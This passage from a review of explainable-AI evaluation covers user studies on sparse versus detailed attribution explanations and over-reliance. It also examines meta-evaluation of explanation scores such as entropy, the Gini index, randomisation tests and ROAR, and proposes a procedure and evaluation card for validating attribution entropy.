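| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of the maps by compressing them as JPEG files. On the husky task, simpler maps correlated strongly with greater usefulness across the six attribution methods tested. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and no method helped with the foxes. File size is also only a rough measure of how concentrated a map is.

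*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests why the gradient method did poorly on huskies but well on leaves. The husky model relied on the background, a coarse feature, and its gradient maps looked noisy. The leaf model seemed to rely on veins or leaf edges, which fine-grained gradient maps can show clearly. The best level of detail for a map therefore seems to depend on which features the model uses.

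The fox maps were about as complex as the others, so complexity did not explain their failure. Colin and colleagues suggest that they failed because a map shows where to look but not what matters there. The highlighted regions looked very similar in the two species, so a map that highlighted the ears, for example, would not show which ear shape the model associates with each species, however sparse it was.

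*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared sparse attributions with more detailed ones. Participants saw attributions for the measurements of fictional aliens and predicted whether a model would call each alien healthy. Some saw the most faithful attributions available, while others saw a version with more zeros. The model in this task used few features for each alien, so the sparse version left out nothing important.

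The two versions worked about equally well without time pressure. Under time pressure they still did not differ significantly overall, but the sparse version did better when the researchers compared only the top half of each group. This is weak evidence, since each group had about ten people and the researchers chose some test questions because simulations predicted a difference on them.

Longer explanations may even help in some cases. *CoAX* (2026) simulated people's reasoning about a model that predicts wine quality. As the number of attributes rose, simulated users without explanations understood the model less well, while those given attributions understood it better. This result needs testing on real people.

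### Catching errors

In another task, Nofshin and colleagues asked people whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait to diagnose aliens. The trait often had a small but real influence, with an attribution of around 0.05. Sparse attributions could set such values to zero, and people who saw them did significantly worse than people who saw the faithful attributions. Sparse attributions misled people when they hid the feature people were looking for, though leaving out only irrelevant features did no harm.

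In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether people could use attributions to pick the better of two models. They showed 796 people bar charts for models that predicted Airbnb prices, with 1 to 19 features. The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people chose the more accurate model.

This does not rule out an effect. The estimate was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If these figures are for each additional feature, 18 more features could raise a 50% chance of choosing correctly to as much as 75% or lower it to as little as 37%.

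The explanations helped little. People chose correctly 62% of the time with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 51% to 54% of the time with the weights of two kinds of linear model. They were right 55% of the time with random bars, possibly because some chose the model with the smaller displayed error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a model's weights can make its mistakes harder for them to correct. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overvalued the apartment because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the weights followed this prediction more closely than those who didn't. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from its odd layout. This comparison combines the two- and eight-feature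 models, so it can't separate the effect of showing two weights from that of showing eight.

### Confidence without accuracy

A cleaner map can make people trust a model more even if the model is less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps from three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a component that smooths the network's internal signals. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for pictures of clothing and the second is for colour photographs.

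| Training | Gini index | Accuracy | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54, 0.49 | 89.9%, 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.74, 0.68 | 79.9%, 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 0.73, 0.67 | 80.3%, 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The students rated their trust in the adversarially trained networks about one point higher, although these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The networks did resist attacks much better, which was a reason to trust them in that setting, but the students were not asked about attacks. They also never had to predict an output or find an error, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps looked rather than how well the students understood the networks.

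Smoothing slightly lowered the maps' Gini index but raised the students' ratings, so the students did not simply prefer the sparsest maps. Some described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharp but incomplete.

A clean map may make people more confident because it removes a visible reason for doubt. A highlight on the right object can also make people expect a correct answer without improving their predictions, as in the study by Ray and colleagues.

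In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the small visible model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the large hidden one, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Over-reliance is a particular concern in medicine. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), however, describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate, as well as more receptive to the AI's advice, when explanations were based on features of the individual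 case than when they were based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking people how much they trust an explanation may not reveal how much they rely on it.

Experts can also find maps unconvincing. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific.

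Shorter explanations do not always increase over-reliance, and detail can also make an explanation persuasive. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which detailed explanations from a medical system increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### When a shorter explanation is worth the loss

Supporters of sparse maps can reply that a short explanation is better than a complete one that nobody reads. The apartment experiments support this, since people who saw all eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none. But a short explanation is useful only if it keeps the information its reader needs.

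To predict a decision, the reader needs to know that the omitted features could not reverse it. Suppose a model approves a loan when the sum of eight terms is above zero, and the explanation shows only the two largest. For one applicant these are +2.0 and +1.2, and for another they are +1.7 and −1.5. In both cases the absolute values of the six omitted terms add up to 0.5, so the explanation covers 86% of the total absolute attribution.

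The first applicant's visible terms add up to 3.2, so the omitted terms cannot change the decision. The second applicant's add up to only 0.2, and the omitted terms could bring the total down to −0.3. Both explanations omit the same share of the attribution, but only the first is enough to predict the decision with certainty. For a deep network, checking whether the omitted features could change the prediction requires running the model while those features vary, as is done when measuring effective complexity.

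For someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, even a tiny contribution matters, so the explanation should always include that feature's score. It also helps to state how much attribution the explanation leaves out, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the model ignored a missing feature or the explanation omitted it.

Someone trying to catch a model's mistakes may need information that no attribution map contains. In the apartment experiments, a note that the apartment was unusual helped people who could see the model's weights correct its error, without shortening the explanation.

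## How to test a score for explanations

Researchers can test a classifier against correct labels, but they rarely have a correct attribution map to compare with, because nobody knows exactly what a deep network relied on. To show that low entropy marks a good explanation, they therefore have to compare entropy with another score, such as the result of a perturbation test, and that score needs testing too. Testing the scores used to judge explanations is called meta-evaluation.

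In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, then compared three attribution methods using two faithfulness scores. The gradient method came first on one score and last on the other.

They distinguish a score's validity, whether it measures what it should, from its reliability, whether it behaves consistently. They argue that without the true explanation, researchers can test only reliability. This is a limit because a score can be consistent without being valid, like a broken scale that always shows 70 kilograms.

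### Agreement between scores

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compares 14 scores on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods, which produce maps without using the model. It uses 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with two classifiers, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one.

Entropy and the Gini index ranked the twelve methods almost identically. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, was 0.97 and 1.0 for the two ImageNet classifiers and 0.94 for CIFAR-10. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0.97 means the two scores ordered one pair differently.

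This agreement is not evidence that either score measures the quality of an explanation. Both scores use the same absolute values and ignore their positions, so they miss the same problems. The rankings also come from averages over 2,000 pictures, which can hide disagreements about individual maps. Saifullah and colleagues found much weaker agreement between the two scores in their study of document models.

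Faithfulness scores agreed far less. No two of them correlated significantly for all three combinations of classifier and dataset. Even the same score could give different rankings depending on whether Stassin and colleagues replaced removed pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. For one perturbation test, the correlation between the rankings from two of these choices fell below 0.2. Whether entropy appears to agree with faithfulness could therefore depend on which replacement is used.

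### Dummy maps

A dummy map contains no information about the model, so researchers can often say in advance how a sound score should rank it. Stassin and colleagues used three kinds: a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the output of an edge-detecting Sobel filter, and a smooth bump in the centre of the picture that was the same for every photograph.

| Type of score | What earns a good score | Results for the dummy maps |
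|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Few pixels hold most of the attribution | The bump ranked poorly, as expected |
| Robustness | The map hardly changes when the picture changes slightly | The bump ranked well on two scores, as expected, but a third score ranked the edge map among the best |
| Randomisation | The map changes when the model or the explained category changes | The random map ranked well because it changes every time |
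| Faithfulness | Removing high-scoring pixels affects the output most | No score consistently ranked all three dummies poorly |

Stassin and colleagues made a prediction about the concentration scores only for the bump, which covers a large area. They made none for the edge map, because it depends on the picture, or for the random map, because they considered it variable.

The concentration of a random map with many pixels is predictable, but it depends on how the researcher draws the numbers. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 give a Gini index of about 0.33. Raising each number to the tenth power keeps the pixels in the same order but raises the index to 0.83, so an equally meaningless map looks highly concentrated. The poor rank of the bump therefore does not show that concentration scores can detect meaningless maps in general.

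A stricter dummy is a shuffled copy of a real map, which has the same entropy and Gini index as the original. Identical scores are a serious failure if the score is meant to show whether an explanation is right, but not if it is only meant to measure concentration.

Dummy maps have a weakness, because some are better guesses than others. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so removing the pixels under the central bump may damage the evidence. One faithfulness score ranked the bump best on one dataset and worst on another, and part of that difference could come from the pictures. The random map doesn't benefit from where the subject is, yet two perturbation tests ranked it well for ResNet-50.

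### Resilience to noise and reaction to disruption

MetaQuantus, the framework that Hedström and colleagues propose, tests a score by disturbing the picture or the model. A good score should barely respond to a minor disturbance and should respond clearly to a disruptive one. The test has three steps:

1. **Disturb.** Add random numbers to the pixels, or multiply the network's weights by random numbers that average 1. A disturbance counts as minor if the predicted category stays the same and as disruptive if it changes. For pictures, typical ranges are −0.001 to 0.001 for minor noise and 0 to 1 for disruptive noise.
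2. **Compare.** Compute new maps and their scores, repeat this several times, and summarise the results in four numbers between 0 and 1. Two describe the response to minor disturbances: how similar the scores stay, and how often attribution methods keep their ranks. The other two describe the response to disruption: how much the scores change, and how often they get worse.
3. **Average.** Take the mean of the four numbers. A perfect result is 1.

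The table shows ImageNet results, averaged over disturbances to the image and the model. The last column is for a sham score, which always returns the same values and which Hedström and colleagues built to check their framework.

| Quantity | Entropy | Gini index | Faithfulness correlation | Sham score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar (minor) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Methods keep their ranks (minor) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 1 |
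| Scores change (disruptive) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Scores get worse (disruptive) | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Entropy's average was only slightly higher than the sham score's. On three other image collections, entropy's average was even lower, between 0.52 and 0.54. The Gini index did better than entropy on all four collections.

However, the average is a poor guide to usefulness. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, which does run the model, had a lower average than a sham score that ignores the model, the picture and the map. The sham score fails completely on disruption, but this is obvious only from the separate numbers.

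The first row, the average p-value from a test of whether the scores shifted, is also hard to interpret. If a disturbance causes only random variation, p-values average about 0.5, so a well-behaved score would normally get about that rather than 1. Even a tiny shift gives a low p-value if it goes in the same direction in most pictures. Entropy's 0.20 may reflect such shifts, because the methods kept their ranks throughout.

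The fourth row matters most for claims about entropy. After a disruption that changed the prediction, entropy got worse in only 17% of cases, while the Gini index got worse in 53%. The paper does not explain this gap, even though the two scores usually agree closely. A disrupted model can produce a concentrated map, so the result is evidence against treating low entropy as a sign of a good explanation, but not against using entropy to measure concentration.

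### Randomising the model

Researchers have used the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues to rank attribution methods by how much their maps change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that such rankings favour noisy maps.

The usual measure of change is the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and depends partly on how strongly the patches correlate. Noise is uncorrelated with other images, so a noisy map appears to change completely. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches do not correlate negatively, those with zero correlation have the lowest expected similarity. Gradients in many deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient maps pass the test whether or not they are faithful.

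Randomising a network from the top down leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of water, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should give the water no relevance before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 network, a lake and some grass remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, while facial features and the outline of a fish stayed visible. In a ResNet-34, shortcut connections carried signals around a randomised layer and the outputs still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

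These biases may explain why randomisation and perturbation tests disagree. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the randomisation test but clearly outperformed the gradient method and Integrated Gradients in a perturbation test, in which Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy. The treatment of signs also affects the randomisation test. Integrated Gradients passes it if its maps keep their signs, according to a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly that Binder and colleagues cite.

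Randomisation can still help explain why two network designs produce maps of different entropy. If the difference remains after randomising every layer of both networks, it probably comes from the designs rather than from what the networks learned. If it disappears, training probably played a part, but this doesn't show that the more concentrated maps are better.

### Removing parts of the input

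The altered pictures in a perturbation test look unlike the network's training data. To address this, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered training pictures, and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy counts as better, because it suggests that the removed pixels held more of the information about the category.

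Retraining creates another problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a bird, removing its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. An accurate map can then get a bad score. Rong and colleagues designed a variant called ROAD in 2022 to reduce this leak. It fills the removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect.

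Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. Their example has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is the value of the first. The model relies on one of the two pixels, and the map gives that pixel a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. ROAR removes the higher-scoring pixel:

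- If the model relies on the first pixel, ROAR removes it, and the new network can only guess the label. It is right 50% of the time.
- If the model relies on the second pixel, ROAR leaves the first one in place, and the new network is right 100% of the time.

If both cases are equally likely, the average accuracy is 75%. Now replace each map with one that gives the first pixel the sum of the two scores, which is 3, and the second pixel slightly less. This map is the same whichever pixel the model uses, so it contains no information about the model. ROAR now always removes the first pixel, and the accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement.

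The example is artificial, but Song and colleagues found a similar effect on three image collections. They blurred the maps, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the picture, so neither can add information about the model. The table shows in how many of 81 comparisons these operations improved the average score.

| Test | Blurring | Largest score nearby |
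|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 | 74 |
| ROAD | 78 | 76 |

Some of the improvements were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. The bias probably arises because removing a solid area destroys more of a picture's content than removing scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without reference to the model, accuracy after retraining was 71% if they removed single pixels and 28% if they removed one rectangle.

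This bias could mislead anyone who uses ROAR to validate entropy. Apart from effects at the edges, blurring a map of non-negative scores cannot lower its entropy, because it averages neighbouring scores. The more diffuse version of the same map therefore tends to do better in ROAR, and researchers could conclude that diffuse maps are more faithful when they are only smoother. A comparison that included Grad-CAM could have the opposite bias, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid limits its entropy and its smoothness may improve its ROAR result.

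### Tasks with known answers

Another approach is to build a task in which the researcher knows where the evidence is, as Arras and colleagues did with questions about computer-generated objects. The researcher can then check whether a map highlights that evidence, but the network may have learned to use other cues. Hedström and colleagues note that even expert annotations may not reflect how a model decides, and that knowing the correct explanation requires perfect knowledge of the model.

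A localisation score also depends on the size of the marked region. In the image datasets that Hedström and colleagues used, some boxes covered 25% of the image and others up to 64%. A map that spreads its attribution evenly puts 25% of it inside a box of the first size and 64% inside a box of the second, so a score of 60% could be excellent for one image and worse than chance for another. Hedström and colleagues suggest that large boxes are why localisation scores often changed little under disruption.

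When we write a model by hand, we know which inputs it uses. We can then compare an attribution map's entropy with a correct value, rather than assuming that lower or higher is better. For a model that adds up k equally important inputs and ignores the rest, the correct entropy is ln k.

An attribution method that always gives concentrated maps would do well if methods were ranked by lowest entropy, but it would fail this test at k = 16. The test's models are far simpler than trained networks, so a method that is exact for a sum may still fail on a deep network.

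### Maps as hints for a student model

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, published in March 2026, judges maps by how much they help another model. The researchers took maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and fed them to an untrained one, the student. Each map has a score for every pair of a source word and a translated word. The student learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language and received the maps during both training and testing.

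The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The maps came from the Marian-MT teacher and were multiplied with the student's attention scores in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence.

| Maps given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
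| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| ValueZeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Near-diagonal | 21.6 | 24.1 | 37.3 |

The three most helpful methods had lower entropy than the others, but low entropy alone did not make a map useful. The near-diagonal map in the last row links the first source word to the first translated word, the second to the second, and so on, whatever the words mean. It is highly concentrated by design, yet it lowered BLEU by 2.9 to 4.2 points, more than the 2.1 to 2.9 points lost with random maps.

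Maps from the larger teacher, mBART, are a less artificial exception. Its attention weights had low entropy because the last source token received most of the weight for every translated word. Adding these maps to the student's attention scores, rather than multiplying the scores by them, lowered German BLEU by 1.1 points, whereas ValueZeroing maps raised it by 17.3.

A further experiment suggests that the position of the strongest scores matters more than the overall shape of the map. The researchers trained another network to reproduce each method's maps. Its success at recovering the three top source words for each translated word correlated with BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, while a measure of mismatch over all the words correlated only weakly and unstably with BLEU. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so it may partly reflect differences that had little effect on the student. However,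 these correlations cover only eight methods.

The test may reward a method for revealing more of the answer rather than for describing the teacher better. In the main experiment, the researchers computed the maps for the reference translation and gave them to the student at test time, so the maps could reveal something about that translation. A second experiment used the teacher's own translations as the target and had broadly similar results, but those maps could still reveal the target.

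The other bias favours maps that resemble attention, because the student receives them through its attention mechanism. The two best methods come from the teacher's attention mechanism. The ranking changed when the researchers inserted the maps into the part of the student that connects the translation to the source. For French, multiplying by the attention maps there gave a BLEU score of 19.9, compared with 27.0 without maps. Integrated Gradients gave 31.7. The link between low entropy and usefulness depended on where the maps were inserted.

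### Validating a claim about entropy

Since each test has known faults, a claim about entropy needs support from several that fail in different ways. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim and an outside criterion.** The criterion must not come from the map. It could be accuracy on data from another hospital, the effect of removing a suspected shortcut, or people's success in predicting the model's answers.
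2. **Fix the measurement.** Use the same inputs, explained output, attribution method, settings and resolution for every model. State how negative scores enter the formula and what total normalises the map.
3. **Vary the arbitrary choices.** Repeat the comparison with another attribution method, the Gini index, and the squares and square roots of the scores.
4. **Include dummy maps.** Shuffled copies have the same entropy as the real maps, so any test of faithfulness or localisation that also gives them good results is unsuitable as a criterion. Maps from randomised networks show how much of the entropy comes from the design and the pictures.
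5. **Match the models.** If low entropy is supposed to reveal something that accuracy does not, such as reliance on sound evidence, compare models with equal accuracy and training length. If it is supposed to predict accuracy, match training length only.
6. **Test on new models.** Choose any threshold on one group of models and evaluate it on another. Check whether entropy adds anything to simpler signals, such as output confidence.

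The last two steps require many models. A study needs about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between entropy and the criterion. Few studies train that many, and a comparison of five or ten models can support only a claim about a very strong relationship.

A standard form for reporting the results already exists. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of scores for explanations. They found that papers often introduce a score without naming the property it measures or the conditions in which it is valid, and seldom test its sensitivity. They propose a card to accompany each new score, with fields for its purpose, assumptions, validation, failures and relationship to other scores. One field is for gaming risk, meaning the ways a method could get a good score without better explanations. A card for attribution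 entropy might include these entries:

| Field | Entry for attribution entropy |
|---|---|
| Target property | Concentration of the map, not faithfulness or correctness |
| Grounding level | A calculation on the map, without people or a practical task |
| Assumptions | The sizes of the scores are meaningful, and the features are suitable units |
| Validation evidence | Results of the six steps above, including failures |
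| Gaming risk | Squaring the scores or discarding weak ones lowers entropy without changing the model |
| Known failure cases | Tasks with widespread evidence, concentrated shortcuts, shuffled maps |
| Disagreement handling | Report the Gini index too, and prefer the outside criterion if they conflict |

Gipiškis and Kurasova do not prescribe a particular test, so a completed card does not prove that a score is valid. They suggest that workshops adopt the cards first and that reviewers check whether authors have filled in the main fields in enough detail.
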